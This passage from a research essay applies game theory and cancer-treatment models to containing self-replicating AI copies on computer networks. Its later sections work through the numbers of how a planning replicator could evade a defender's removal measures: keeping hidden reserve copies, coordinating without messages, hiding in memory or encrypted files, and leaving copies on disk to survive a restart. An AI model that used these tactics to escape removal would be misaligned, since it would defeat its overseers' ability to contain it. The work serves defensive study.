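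Von Stengel and Zamir warn that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. An outbreak might involve dozens of companies and governments as defenders and, if the copies did not coordinate, thousands of independent followers. A defender also would not know the replicator's payoffs exactly, although *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2017) shows how a leader can plan for the worst of several possibilities.

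### Guards who may not be watched

Korzhyk and colleagues addressed a practical problem with the programs that helped place checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport and assign air marshals to flights. These programs were based on leader-and-follower games and assumed that attackers study the guards before choosing a target. If an attacker doesn't do this, or can't see undercover officers, the defender is not a leader in this sense, and its best policy might be different.

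The researchers analysed security games, in which guarding a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The two sides may value the targets differently, so the games need not be zero-sum. They proved that the defender's Stackelberg policy is also a Nash policy if the attacker strikes one target and any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. The defender can then use that policy without knowing whether the attacker is watching. The airport meets the condition on guards because each patrol covers one place.

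The proof relies on a similarity between security games and zero-sum games. In a security game, the defender's Nash policies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best possible payoff, even though the defender cares about its own losses, not the attacker's gains. When the defender can adjust the cover on each target separately, the best policy to commit to is one of these Nash policies.

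Air marshals don't meet the condition, because they fly complete round trips. A marshal could in principle travel as an ordinary passenger on one leg, but attackers would have to believe that he would do nothing during a hijacking. Korzhyk and colleagues show how much failing the condition can matter, using an example with four targets and one guard, who covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker is interested only in 1 and 2, and the defender would much rather it chose 1. If the attacker is watching, the guard should spend half his time on 3 and 4, because covering 1 and 2 more often would make the attacker prefer target 2. The defender's payoff is then 9.5. If the attacker is not watching, the guard's time on 3 and 4 can't influence its choice, so in equilibrium he stays with 1 and 2, the attacker strikes target 2, and the defender's payoff is −2.

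A replicator would probably attack many machines at once, and the result often fails when an attacker can strike several targets. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker strikes two of three targets and the defender has one guard. The defender loses 11 if the first target is attacked while unguarded and 10 if it is attacked while guarded, so a guard there is useful mainly as a deterrent. If the attacker can observe the defender's policy, the defender guards the first target two thirds of the time, the attacker chooses the other two, and the average loss is 5. If the attacker can't observe the policy, the defender has no reason to guard the first target, the attacker is certain to hit it, and the average loss is 12.5.

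To find out how common such cases are, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each combination of settings. With one attack at a time, the Stackelberg policy failed to be a Nash policy in fewer than 6 per cent of the games, even where guards had to cover fixed groups of targets. With two or three simultaneous attacks, it failed in many games. A defender facing a replicator with many copies therefore cannot assume that the same policy will be best whether or not the replicator is studying it.

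### Tumours that were never worth leading

Stein and colleagues prove that, in their cancer model, leading gives the doctor no advantage when the doctor's objective doesn't include resistance. In that case, losing the lead doesn't hurt the doctor.

The result is surprising because resistance affects the size of the tumour, which the doctor still cares about. The result holds because, when cells compete only through their total number, natural selection favours the trait that makes the population as large as possible at the given dose. Near that maximum, a small change in the trait barely changes the population's size.

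A variation on the example of the dose m and resistance u makes this concrete. Suppose that the tumour settles at a size of

x = 1 − m(1 − u) − u²/2,

so that the drug shrinks the tumour, resistance cancels part of the effect, and being resistant slows growth. For any dose, the size is greatest at u = m, and that is where selection takes the cells. Let the doctor's result be Q = −x − m², which counts only size and toxicity. A doctor who takes resistance as given sets m = (1 − u)/2, and the process settles at m = u = 1/3. A doctor who foresees the resistance puts u = m into the formula first, maximises −1 + m − 3m²/2, and also arrives at 1/3. Foresight has earned nothing.

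The theorem also covers actions that leave the trait unchanged, as in a second fishery model from the same paper. Up to a fishing effort of 0.45, the fish keep the trait that lets them use their habitat best. Above that, they split into two forms that are both harder to catch. If the most profitable effort for unchanged fish is below 0.45, a manager who ignores evolution does as well as one who foresees it. If that effort is higher, the manager with foresight stops at 0.45, while the one who ignores evolution fishes above it.

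These results put a bound only on what a leader can lose when it can no longer foresee the response to its policy. A population that could plan might do harm in ways the models leave out, such as staying small until the doctor ended treatment.

A doctor may have to rely on luck even when treating cells that cannot plan. *Evolutionarily Stable Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2026) studies treatments after which the cells could settle into any of several stable states. An optimistic doctor assumes they will settle into the state that is best for the doctor, while a pessimistic one chooses the treatment whose worst stable state is least bad. The cells don't choose between these states, but coordinated AI replicators could pick the one they wanted. In a game of pure conflict, they would pick the worst state for the defender, which is the one a pessimist plans for.

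### Policies tuned to one opponent

In the two-server game, the unavoidable and avoidable losses are both 0.25, but they need not be equal in general. In poker, the avoidable loss can be much larger. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured it in two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes, using seven poker programs as opponents. They typically recorded a program playing five million hands, used the record to model its habits, and computed a policy to beat that model. Then they played each of the seven policies against all the programs, including one that approximated a Nash equilibrium.

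The unit of winnings is a thousandth of a small bet per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750. The players have equal chances, so the guaranteed value is zero and anything a player wins is exploitation gain. The results for policies tuned to A60, a very weak program, were the most extreme:

| Policy | Result against A60 | Average against the other seven programs |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to A60 | +2,170 | −472 |
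| Tuned to A60, with limited risk | +582 | +7 |
| Near equilibrium | +93 | +51 |

The policy in the top row won enormous amounts from A60 and lost to every other program. The other six tuned policies all lost to A60, even though it played badly, because they were tuned to exploit different mistakes. Even a small difference between the model and the real opponent reduced winnings considerably. Two of the programs came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. Against one of them, the policy tuned to it won 106, while the policy tuned to the other won 75.

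The middle row of the table shows the researchers' remedy. They assumed that the opponent would follow the model with some probability and otherwise play as well as possible, and computed the best policy against that mixture. This is the same calculation as with q in the two-server game. They proved that no policy with equal or lower exploitability earns more against the model than one found this way. By varying the probability, a player can choose how much risk to accept.

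In the two-server game, each extra 0.1 of safety reduces the exploitation gain by 0.1. The trade-off is much better in poker, at least at first. Johanson and colleagues found that giving up a small part of the gain removed most of the exploitability. They then tested combinations of four policies against two programs that they had not used to build those policies. The combination of cautious policies beat both programs by more than the near-equilibrium program did, while the combination of fully tuned policies did badly. A defender that has studied one replicator and expects to meet a slightly different one is in much the same position.

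Playing safe is harder when nobody can compute the safe policy. Go is a game of pure conflict, so a policy that loses nothing by being known must exist, but the game is far too large for anyone to find it. The strongest programs approximate it by playing millions of games against themselves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of one of these programs, KataGo. The attacker eventually won more than 97 per cent of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level, yet human amateurs could beat the attacker. It usually won by leading KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that KataGo failed to recognise. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help.

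KataGo had met few such positions while playing against itself, so its long record of wins did not reveal the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on these positions, training it in repeated rounds against new attackers, and using a different neural network design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring.

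A defender that can't compute its guaranteed value can only estimate it by searching for the best attack on its policy. Each attack found shows that the policy is at least that exploitable, but a failed search may only mean that the search wasn't thorough enough. Tests of AI safeguards have had the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and got past most of them, although the original tests of the majority had found almost no successful attacks.

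## Short-sighted cells and planning copies

Better training could at least reduce the mistakes that made the poker programs and KataGo lose. A tumour stays short-sighted because it evolves by natural selection. Selection also makes sensitive and resistant cells compete, even though the tumour as a whole would survive treatment better if they left room for each other. Doctors exploit both this competition and the tumour's short-sightedness.

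### The slope under today's dose

Stein and colleagues describe the evolution of a trait with the equation

du/dt = σ · ∂G/∂v, evaluated at v = u.

As before, u is the population's trait, x its size and m the dose. G(v, u, x, m) is the fitness of a single cell with trait v in that population. The slope ∂G/∂v gives the fitness that a cell would gain by being slightly more resistant than its neighbours. If the slope is positive, the more resistant cells leave more descendants and u rises. If it is negative, u falls. The factor σ sets how fast u changes, and it is larger when cells differ more and pass their differences on more reliably.

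The only dose in the equation is the present one, m, even if the doctor has already written tomorrow's dose on the patient's chart.

Salvioli, Garjani and colleagues (2024), in *Stackelberg Evolutionary Games of Cancer Treatment*, give a fitness function that puts numbers on the slope:

G = 0.45e^(−0.8v) × (share of room still free) − 0.01 − m/(2 + 10v).

The first term is the birth rate, the second is the natural death rate, and the third is the rate at which the drug kills cells. Resistance lowers the first and third. In a half-full tumour whose cells have a resistance of 0.5, the slope is about +0.08 at the highest tolerable dose (m = 1), so resistance rises. With no drug, the slope is about −0.12, so the cells begin to lose their resistance as soon as the doctor stops treatment, even if it will resume next week.

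### How sensitive cells crowd out resistant ones

The rivalry between cell types needs a model with two populations. *Ensemble Optimal Control for Managing Drug Resistance in Cancer Therapies* uses a standard form in which both types share the same limited room. With invented numbers, and time in weeks, it becomes

dS/dt = 0.5(1 − N/1000)S − 0.1S
dR/dt = 0.25(1 − N/1000)R − 0.1R,

where S and R are the numbers of sensitive and resistant cells and N is their total. Resistant cells multiply half as fast, and a tenth of all cells die each week. To keep things simple, let the drug kill every sensitive cell at once and no resistant ones.

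Suppose the tumour has 690 sensitive cells and 100 resistant ones. Only about a fifth of the room is free, so resistant cells are born at about 5 per cent a week and die at 10 per cent. Their number falls by nearly 5 per cent a week, and after a year without the drug only about 8 are left. If the doctor gives the drug on the first day, the 100 resistant cells no longer compete with sensitive cells for room and start growing by 12.5 per cent a week. Cancer researchers call this competitive release. The resistant cells then reach 300 after 11 weeks of treatment, compared with 29 weeks of treatment if the doctor waits a year before starting. A real doctor would not leave a tumour that large untreated for a year, but shorter pauses work on the same principle.

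The deaths matter as much as the difference in birth rates. If no cells died, both types would stop growing when they ran out of room, and the resistant cells would stay at whatever number they had reached. *Spatial structure impacts adaptive therapy by shaping intra-tumoral competition* supports this with simulations in which, without cell turnover, a slower birth rate for resistant cells delays the tumour's growth but adds little to the suppression by sensitive cells.

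Salvioli and colleagues found that competition between cells can also change which dose is best. In the earlier model they extended, all cells competed equally, and a higher constant dose always meant a smaller tumour. In their model, sensitive cells hold back resistant cells much more than resistant cells hold back sensitive ones, and a moderate dose can leave a smaller tumour than the highest dose.

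Experiments have tested how often real cells behave like this. *A Systematic Review of Evidence for the Cost of Therapeutic Resistance* (Kane, Mestas and colleagues, 2025) found 47 experiments in which researchers grew sensitive and resistant cancer cells together without the drug. The resistant cells lost in 68 per cent of them, won in 28 per cent and drew in the rest. The result depended on how the cells resisted the drug. Cells that had changed their metabolism, for instance, lost in only two of six experiments.

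Which cells outgrow the others also depends on their surroundings. Hockings, Lakatos and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Therapy Exploits Fitness Deficits in Chemotherapy-Resistant Ovarian Cancer*, grew chemotherapy-sensitive and chemotherapy-resistant cells in the same dish. The resistant cells increased their share when nutrients were plentiful, but the sensitive cells outgrew them when nutrients were scarce. The difference was 0.08 doublings a day, enough to double the ratio of sensitive to resistant cells every 12 or 13 days. In mice whose tumours were at least four-fifths sensitive cells, adaptive therapy controlled most of the tumours until the experiment ended. Tumours made up entirely of resistant cells all progressed within eight weeks. The mice on adaptive therapy also received more of the drug in total than those on standard treatment, so competition between the cells may not explain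 all of the benefit.

The evidence from patients is encouraging but limited. Salvioli and colleagues describe the first trial of adaptive therapy, in which 16 men with advanced prostate cancer went a median of about 30 months before the disease progressed, compared with about 14 months on standard treatment.

### A population that keeps a reserve

Suppose the same 790 individuals are copies of an AI replicator on a network with room for 1,000. The 690 fast copies spread openly, and the defender has a measure that removes all of them. The 100 quiet copies can survive the measure but spread half as fast. The defender will start the measure on a randomly chosen future date and keep it going. The replicator knows this policy but not the date, and it wants as many copies as possible over the next several years.

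If the fast copies spread whenever they can, they will crowd out the quiet ones, just as sensitive cells do. The fast copies could prevent this by not spreading whenever the total reaches 600, the level at which the quiet copies' births match their deaths. The replicator would then be almost a quarter smaller than it is now.

A much cheaper way is for fast copies to hand over machines. If they install quiet copies on about five of their own machines each week, the reserve stays at 100. The total then stays at about 787 instead of climbing towards 800. Suppose the measure happens to start after a year:

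| | Short-sighted population | Planning population |
|---|---|---|
| Total just before the measure | 799 | 787 |
| Quiet copies left when it starts | 8 | 100 |
| Weeks until they number 300 | 29 | 11 |

Over the year, keeping the reserve reduces the planning population by an average of about eight copies, or 1 per cent. The population makes up this loss within four weeks of the start of the measure. A reserve of 100 is not necessarily the best size. The sooner the replicator expects the measure, the more machines it should hand over.

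Waiting a year cut the quiet copies from 100 to 8 in the short-sighted population, but that reduction was an exploitation gain, which disappears when the population can plan. Against planning copies, the defender would do better to start the measure at once, because waiting only leaves hundreds of fast copies running.

A replicator that knew the exact date would not need a reserve. It could leave every copy fast until the week before and then convert them. Some cancer cells also switch between sensitive and resistant states, and *Adaptive Therapy for Metastatic Melanoma* includes a model of this. But the cells in the model switch at fixed rates, so they can't time the change to the treatment schedule.

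### How far ahead a replicator needs to look

A replicator that counts only the copies it will have next week has no reason to keep a reserve. But a replicator can have a reason to keep one without calculating a year ahead. Chess programs rarely search to the end of a game; they look some moves ahead and then estimate how good the resulting position is. If a replicator estimated that a quiet copy was worth slightly more than a fast one, it would hand over machines while looking only one step ahead.

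*Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) studies how much a fully rational player can win from an opponent that looks only a fixed number of moves ahead. The rational player leads, and the opponent follows by choosing the move that leads to the positions with the highest estimated value. Kroer and Sandholm describe evolution as typically a follower that looks one move ahead.

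The researchers used two very small forms of poker. Kuhn poker has three cards and one round of betting, and its diagram of possible moves has 55 points. The other game, called KJ, has two kings, two jacks and two rounds of betting, and its diagram has 199 points. The follower looked one or two moves ahead. To produce its estimates of positions, the researchers took each position's true value when both sides play an equilibrium and added random errors of varying size.

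Follow-up work by Kroer and colleagues gives exact figures for the same games. The table shows the leader's average winnings per hand in chips, where each player puts in one chip at the start. The leader knows the follower's estimates almost exactly.

| Game and follower's lookahead | Leader's guaranteed value | Winnings when the follower's errors are small | Winnings when they are large |
|---|---|---|---|
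| Kuhn poker, one move | −0.06 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Kuhn poker, two moves | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.87 |
| KJ, one move | 0 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| KJ, two moves | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

In Kuhn poker, a follower that looks two moves ahead and has good estimates gives away almost nothing. When its estimates have large errors, looking a second move ahead doesn't help it at all. Kroer and Sandholm conclude that a short-sighted player with exact estimates often does as well as a rational one. Nearly exact estimates are less reliable, and in KJ the two-move follower still lost two-thirds of a chip per hand. A defender therefore can't tell how much it will gain from a replicator's short horizon unless it also knows how well the replicator judges its position.

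Kroer and Sandholm give a counterexample showing that even exact estimates can fail. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) explains the problem using a variant of rock-paper-scissors. At equilibrium, each first move has the same value. A player that looks one move ahead and sees only these values has no reason to mix its moves, and might play rock every time. The paper's remedy is for the player to assume that the opponent can choose among several ways of continuing from the point where the search stops. With enough of these, the player's policy is part of a Nash equilibrium. A replicator could use the same method to make a short search safe.

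A second move of lookahead also makes the defender's problem harder. When the follower looks one move ahead and can see the whole state of the game, Kroer and Sandholm can efficiently compute the leader's best policy, provided the follower does not settle ties in the leader's favour. If the follower looks two moves ahead, the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Their program solved KJ in seconds but could not solve a poker game with 1,935 points in two hours.

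All these winnings depend on the leader having the right model of the follower's estimates. Kroer and Sandholm warn that if the model is wrong, the follower may be able to exploit the leader instead. In the follow-up, a leader in KJ that allows for errors of 0.1 in its model still wins 1.33 from the one-move follower, but its winnings from the two-move follower fall from 0.67 to 0.05. A defender that allows for such errors can therefore still gain from a very short-sighted opponent, but it loses nearly all of its gain against one that sees slightly further.

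Kroer and colleagues measured the cost of a wrong model in another game, where two patrols try to catch an intruder who plans fully and is heading for one of three targets. The leader expected a payoff of 0.842, but this could fall to 0.474 when the intruder's values for the targets differed by up to 1 from the leader's assumptions. A leader that allowed for a wide range of values got 0.667 in every case tested. With a narrower range, however, the worst result was 0.417, lower than when the leader made no allowance for error.

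Kroer and Sandholm are less worried about wrong models in biology, because they don't expect short-sighted agents to design a policy around the leader's mistake. They add that several short-sighted players might need to coordinate to design one. AI copies might be able to coordinate in this way, which tumour cells cannot do.

### Copies that compete, drift apart or lose contact

The planning population in the example acts as one player, which requires its copies to share a goal and divide the work.

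A fast copy that hands over its machine gives up its own place so that the population will do better later. If each copy cares only about its own survival, none has a reason to do this. This is a form of the prisoner's dilemma, in which the group does best if everyone cooperates, but each player does better by defecting. Stein and colleagues note that natural selection generally leads to defection in this game unless the players meet repeatedly or cooperators tend to meet each other.

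Digital copying could prevent selection from doing the same to a replicator. If every copy is exact, selection has no inherited differences to act on, so σ is zero. Copies that start with a shared goal would then keep it. But copies may edit themselves, collect different notes or receive different instructions. A replicator may also spread a different model. In the Palisade experiments, Claude models spread a Qwen model, which may not share Claude's goals.

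The damage a selfish line of copies would do depends on how the others cooperate. If some fast copies in the example keep all their machines while the rest hand over five a week, the selfish line gains on the others by only 0.7 per cent a week and takes about two years to double its share. If the population instead relies on restraint and holds its total at 600, a selfish line grows by 10 per cent a week and doubles in seven weeks. A defender hoping for copies to turn on each other would therefore have to wait a long time if the burden of cooperating were small and widely shared.

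Cutting the links between copies would help the defender more, but the copies could still keep the reserve going without messages if each fast copy followed the same rule and had a 0.7 per cent chance of handing over its machine each week. Identical copies could also guess what the others would do by working out what they would do themselves. These guesses would get worse the longer the copies were out of contact, because their information would increasingly differ.

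Copies that follow a fixed rule also can't respond to anything new. If the defender found a way to remove quiet copies, isolated fast copies that had not learned of this would keep handing over their machines. They would then resemble the switching cells in the melanoma model, and the defender could again steer the population by changing its measures.

Replicators released by different groups might compete for machines, much as tumour cells compete for room. Removing the faster replicator could then let a slower, better hidden one grow, so the defender would have the same reason to hold back as a doctor treating a tumour. But the replicators might also agree to share the machines, which tumour cells cannot do, and the defender would need to know whether they had agreed before relying on their rivalry.

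## Evolutionary traps against an adversary that sees the second step

An evolutionary trap is meant to destroy a whole tumour, whereas adaptive therapy leaves part of it alive. The trap works only if the cells adapt to the first treatment even though this makes them vulnerable to the second. Tumour cells do this because they can't foresee the second treatment, but an opponent that can foresee it might not adapt in the same way.

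The idea comes from pest control. A new pesticide may kill nearly all of a pest population, but within some generations a resistant one replaces it. *A theoretical quantitative model for evolution of cancer chemotherapy resistance* describes how introducing a natural enemy can work better, if the pest can escape it only by changing in a way that slows its breeding. The pest then suffers whether or not it adapts. In 2009 the cancer researchers Robert Gatenby, Joel Brown and Thomas Vincent proposed doing the same to tumours, and called the approach an evolutionary double bind.

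Luddy, West and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Double-Bind Treatment Using Radiation Therapy and Natural Killer Cell-Based Immunotherapy*, illustrate the idea with desert rodents, which hide from owls in the bushes and so become easier prey for snakes. Both predators are always present, so even a rodent that understood them perfectly would still be in danger. Doctors, however, often give the two treatments in a double bind one after the other, so a patient's cancer cells meet the second only after adapting to the first. The trap then depends heavily on the cells being unable to anticipate the second treatment.

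The review *Treatment of evolving cancers will require dynamic decision support* uses "evolutionary trap" as another name for the double bind, but ecologists use the term when an animal relies on a cue that served its ancestors well and that a change in its habitat has made misleading. Mayflies lay their eggs on asphalt because it reflects light much as water does. The mayfly makes its mistake at once, whereas a resistant cell has responded correctly to the drug it faces and suffers only when the doctor changes the drug.

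### From radiation to killer cells

Luddy and colleagues describe their work on prostate cancer cells as the first double bind measured in cancer. The first treatment is radiation, which breaks the cells' DNA. The researchers compared a cell line that had survived 30 doses and adapted to radiation with a line of the same age that had received none. Cells that survive radiation tend to be good at repairing DNA, but they also carry more of certain surface proteins that natural killer cells, a type of immune cell, use to recognise damaged cells. The second treatment is therefore a dose of natural killer cells.

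The resistant cells were about twice as sensitive to the killer cells as the ordinary ones. The researchers also grew the two lines together in different proportions, filmed them for about six days, and fitted a competition model to the results. In the fitted model, killer cells destroyed resistant cells at a rate of 0.056 and ordinary cells at a rate of 0.031. Radiation alone favoured the resistant cells, while killer cells alone favoured the ordinary ones. Radiation followed by killer cells worked better against both lines than either treatment alone.

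Unlike adaptive therapy, this trap works even if resistance doesn't slow the cells' growth. Without treatment, the resistant cells grew slightly faster than the ordinary ones, although the dish could hold fewer of them.

When the killer cells followed radiation, the two fitted rates rose to 0.095 and 0.087, too close for the experiment to distinguish. Radiation had raised levels of the same surface proteins on ordinary cells within 48 hours. Much of the vulnerability therefore seems to come from exposure to radiation, whether or not a cell becomes resistant, so a cell that could anticipate the second treatment might gain little by not adapting. The experiments took place in laboratory dishes, usually with five or ten killer cells for every tumour cell, and Luddy and colleagues say that the approach needs testing in more realistic conditions.

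Other researchers have set traps in living animals. In *Using antagonistic pleiotropy to design a chemotherapy-induced evolutionary trap*, Lin, Rutter and colleagues (2020) switched off genes in leukaemia cells under various drugs to search systematically for genes that help a cell survive one drug but make it more vulnerable to another. Kocer's *Setting a trap for drug-resistant cancers* (2020) reports that they tried nine drugs and found thousands of such cases. In every mouse model they tested, leukaemia that had become resistant to the drug JQ-1 was unusually sensitive to another, ABT-199.

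The best evidence from patients comes from advanced prostate cancer, which Staňková and colleagues cite as an example of doctors anticipating resistance. Doctors first deprive the tumour of male hormones. The cells adapt by making more receptors for these hormones, and high doses of testosterone can then suppress or kill the cells with the most receptors. *Novel hormone therapies for advanced prostate cancer* describes a trial in 195 men whose cancer had progressed despite a hormone-blocking drug. PSA, a blood marker of the disease, fell by more than half in 28 per cent of the men who received testosterone.

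The testosterone also seemed to make the cancer sensitive to hormone-blocking drugs again. In the trial's report, *TRANSFORMER* (2021), men who took testosterone and then the hormone-blocking drug enzalutamide went 28.2 months before their cancer had progressed on both, compared with 19.6 months for men who took them in the opposite order. But men who started on testosterone did not live significantly longer than those who started on enzalutamide.

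### Letting a computer find the trap

Doctors and biologists found these traps largely through knowledge of particular drugs. Sandholm, who proposed planning treatment with game-solving software, wants computers to find longer and less obvious traps. The program would start from a diagram of the game. For HIV, the doctor's moves would be drugs and tests, and the virus's moves would be its likely mutations, many of which researchers have catalogued. The program would look for a plan that steers the virus into a state where an available drug can destroy or weaken it. If the patient carried several strains, each might need a different trap.

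Such a plan could make the patient worse at first to prepare for a much more effective treatment later. A doctor who always chooses whatever helps most today would never consider it. Sandholm points out that this doctor has the same handicap as the disease. Medicine already has some short plans like this, such as giving a drug that makes a tumour more sensitive to radiation, but people designed them by hand.

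Sandholm called his proposal a "wild idea" and had yet to build the game for a real disease. The method depends on evolution being myopic, because the virus has to keep making moves that benefit it immediately but lead it towards the trap. In a footnote, he added that the method could be extended to opponents that look a limited number of moves ahead, though he saw no use for this in biology. The extension might be useful against AI replicators. If a replicator looks two moves ahead, the defender needs a trap that takes effect on the third. But longer traps are harder to compute, and a replicator that had learned to rate exposed positions as bad might avoid one without seeing exactly how it worked.

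### The price of taking the bait

Suppose an AI replicator has 1,000 copies in a company's network, each with its model stored in a file on disk. As the first step of a trap, the defender is about to scan the disks, which will find and remove 100 copies. The replicator can avoid this by deleting the files and keeping every copy only in its machine's working memory. But memory empties when a machine restarts, so the defender could then wipe out all 1,000 copies with the second step, restarting every machine a week later.

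Let g be what the replicator gains now by adapting, L what the second step would cost it later, and p the probability that this step comes and works. Let δ be the weight the replicator gives to next week's losses compared with this week's. It should adapt only if

g > δpL.

Measured in hundreds of copies, g = 1 and L = 10. If p = 0.9 and δ = 0.9, then δpL = 8.1, which is far more than g, so a replicator that plans leaves its files on disk. A myopic population has δ = 0, so it adapts no matter how large or certain the later loss is.

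| Situation | What the replicator does | Its expected loss, in hundreds of copies |
|---|---|---|
| The defender can't restart the machines | Moves into memory | 0 |
| A restart is likely, and the replicator is myopic | Moves into memory | 8.1 |
| A restart is likely, and the replicator plans | Stays on disk | 1 |

(A loss next week counts for nine-tenths of a loss now.)

If the defender values each lost copy exactly as the replicator does, the defender loses an exploitation gain of 7.1 because of the replicator's foresight. But the defender is still better off than if it couldn't restart the machines, because then the replicator would move into memory and the scan would find nothing. The restart no longer kills the replicator, but the prospect of it deters the replicator from moving into memory, so the scan removes 100 copies.

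The defender could tempt the replicator back into the trap by making the restart less likely, but p would have to fall below g/(δL), or about 0.11. At that threshold, the replicator's expected loss from the restart, after discounting, is 1, the same as it would lose to the scan by staying on disk, so the trap's expected damage only offsets the bait. A larger bait or a milder second step has the same limit, because a replicator that understands the offer accepts only if accepting leaves it better off than refusing.

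A replicator that can plan can still fall into the trap if it is less patient than the defender. Rearranging the inequality shows that the replicator will accept expected damage of up to 1/δ times the bait. With δ = 0.9, that is 1.11 times. With δ = 0.5, it is twice, so the defender could offer a bait of 1 and expect to destroy 2. If δ is below about 0.11, the replicator takes the original bait even when the restart is 90 per cent likely.

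A trap is also easier to use as a deterrent than as a way to kill. Real traps often fail even against cells that can't plan, because the second treatment has to come at the right time. *Cancer Evolvability Determines Therapy Outcomes*, a simulation study, describes a "cure window". If the doctor changes drugs too early, too few cells have developed the adaptation that the second drug attacks, and if the doctor changes too late, resistant cells may escape. *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction* finds a similar window for two treatments with no special connection. In its simulations, extending the first treatment slightly could remove the cells that would have survived the second, but waiting too long gave the tumour time to grow back and produce new ones.

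Halving the probability p that the restart works also halves the kill in a myopic population, but a defender facing a planner loses nothing until p falls to about 0.11. A second step that is too unreliable to destroy a tumour could therefore still deter a replicator.

### What the replicator has to know

Secret or new traps can still kill a replicator that plans ahead, because the p in the inequality is the replicator's estimate, which may be wrong. Suppose the defender has never restarted the whole network before, and the replicator puts the chance of a restart at 5 per cent when it is actually 90. The replicator then expects a later loss of 0.45, moves into memory to save 1, and falls into the trap just as a tumour would.

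They may not do so for long, because any copies that survive the restart can warn the others. If a trap destroys every copy it catches and any record of how it worked, it can be used again on a population that has had no contact with the first.

A defender cannot hide some second steps. Any replicator that understands computers knows that a restart clears memory, and can only be unsure whether the defender will order one. It has good reason to expect a restart, because once every copy exists only in memory, restarting the machines is clearly in the defender's interest, unless the interruption would do more harm than the copies. The second step of a trap is therefore more credible than many threats, which a player may not want to carry out when the time comes.

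A replicator might also be suspicious without knowing of any particular second step. In this example, it should refuse the adaptation if it thinks the chance of a catch this severe is more than about one in nine. But a replicator that is suspicious of every easy escape will also turn down harmless ones, so the defender benefits from deterrence even where it has set no trap.

Even a replicator that falls for the trap can protect itself by leaving some copies on disk. Suppose it moved 950 copies into memory and left 50 on disk, where the scan would find about five. If the restart then destroyed everything in memory, the remaining 45 could grow back to 1,000 in about two weeks, assuming they doubled every three days and the defender did nothing more. The trap would then have failed in its purpose of removing the whole population.

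### Whether there is another way out

The replicator in the example can avoid the trap because it would lose only 100 copies by staying on disk. If the scan finds 900 instead, g = 9, which is more than 8.1, so the replicator moves into memory even though it expects that a restart will probably follow. A myopic replicator would do the same, so foresight makes no difference to the defender in this case. The trap works even when the replicator anticipates it, because the first step is nearly as destructive as the second.

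A planner will also look for an adaptation that avoids both steps. It might encrypt its files, so that the scan misses them and they survive a restart. If this slows the copies down by as much as losing 40 of them, the replicator loses 0.4, instead of the 1 it would lose by refusing to adapt. The threat of a restart is then worth only 0.4 to the defender. In general, the threat is worth only what the replicator loses by taking its least damaging safe option, which may be very little.

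Cells sometimes find such alternatives by chance. *Sequential Phage Delivery Can Outperform Cocktails by Delaying Cross-Resistance Evolution* describes experiments in which the order of two bacteria-killing viruses mattered. The leading explanation was that one virus, given first, quickly selected bacteria resistant to both, while the other mostly selected bacteria resistant to itself alone, which the next virus could still kill. Doctors can learn the better order from experiments because bacteria will evolve whichever resistance comes most easily. A replicator could search for the equivalent of resistance to both, and might accept a slower or more awkward version than evolution would favour.

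The defender can use both measures at once, as the owls and snakes do, so that the order doesn't matter. Emond, West and colleagues tested this on breast cancer cells in *A novel combination therapy for ER+ breast cancer suppresses drug resistance* (2026). They screened 37 drugs against cells that had become resistant to chemotherapy, and chose disulfiram, a treatment for alcoholism, because it harmed these cells more than ordinary ones. They then grew both kinds of cell together in small clusters and compared giving chemotherapy and disulfiram at the same time with alternating them every week or every two weeks.

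Giving chemotherapy and disulfiram together left the fewest cells. In one of the cell lines, alternating schedules that began with disulfiram even did better than those that began with chemotherapy, although a sequential trap would call for chemotherapy first. Chemotherapy suppressed the ordinary cells while disulfiram suppressed the resistant ones, so neither kind was spared, and the benefit didn't depend on leading the cells from one drug to the other. It is uncertain whether this would help patients. Emond and colleagues note that a completed trial of disulfiram with chemotherapy in recurrent glioblastoma, a brain cancer, found no significant difference in survival at six months.

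Foresight helps a planner much less when both measures are already in force, because no second step is hidden. The planner still chooses the less harmful of the two, so each measure has to be strong enough alone against the copies it targets. Combining an immediate restart with a scan that finds only 100 copies in 1,000 leaves the replicator the same easy choice as before. The defender also has to accept the drawbacks of both measures at once, such as the combined side effects when a doctor gives two drugs.

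Another kind of trap doesn't require the original cells to adapt. In *Programming tumor evolution with selection gene drives to proactively combat drug resistance*, Leighow, Reynolds and colleagues added two genes to some of the cells in a tumour. One makes a cell resistant to the cancer drug, but only while the doctor gives a substance that switches the gene on. The other produces an enzyme that turns a harmless antifungal drug into a poison. The doctor first gives the cancer drug and the switching substance, so that the engineered cells outgrow all the others, including those with natural resistance. The doctor then gives the antifungal, and the engineered cells poison themselves and, as the poison spreads, their neighbours.

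The researchers tested this in mice with human lung cancer cells, of which 10 per cent were engineered and about 3 in 100,000 were naturally resistant. All ten mice without engineered cells relapsed. Of the 12 that had them and received the full treatment, 11 had no palpable tumour after 12 weeks. In an earlier mouse experiment that skipped the first phase, there were too few engineered cells to produce enough poison, and the tumours grew back. In cell cultures, the method also eliminated populations with tens of thousands of different genetic changes, so the doctor does not need to know in advance how a tumour will become resistant.

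The researchers had mixed in the engineered cells before implanting the tumours, which a doctor can't do. Leighow, Hemann and Pritchard (2025), in *Systemic tumor-targeting gene drive vectors proactively eliminate drug resistance in solid tumors*, have since reported a virus that could deliver the genes to cancer that has spread.

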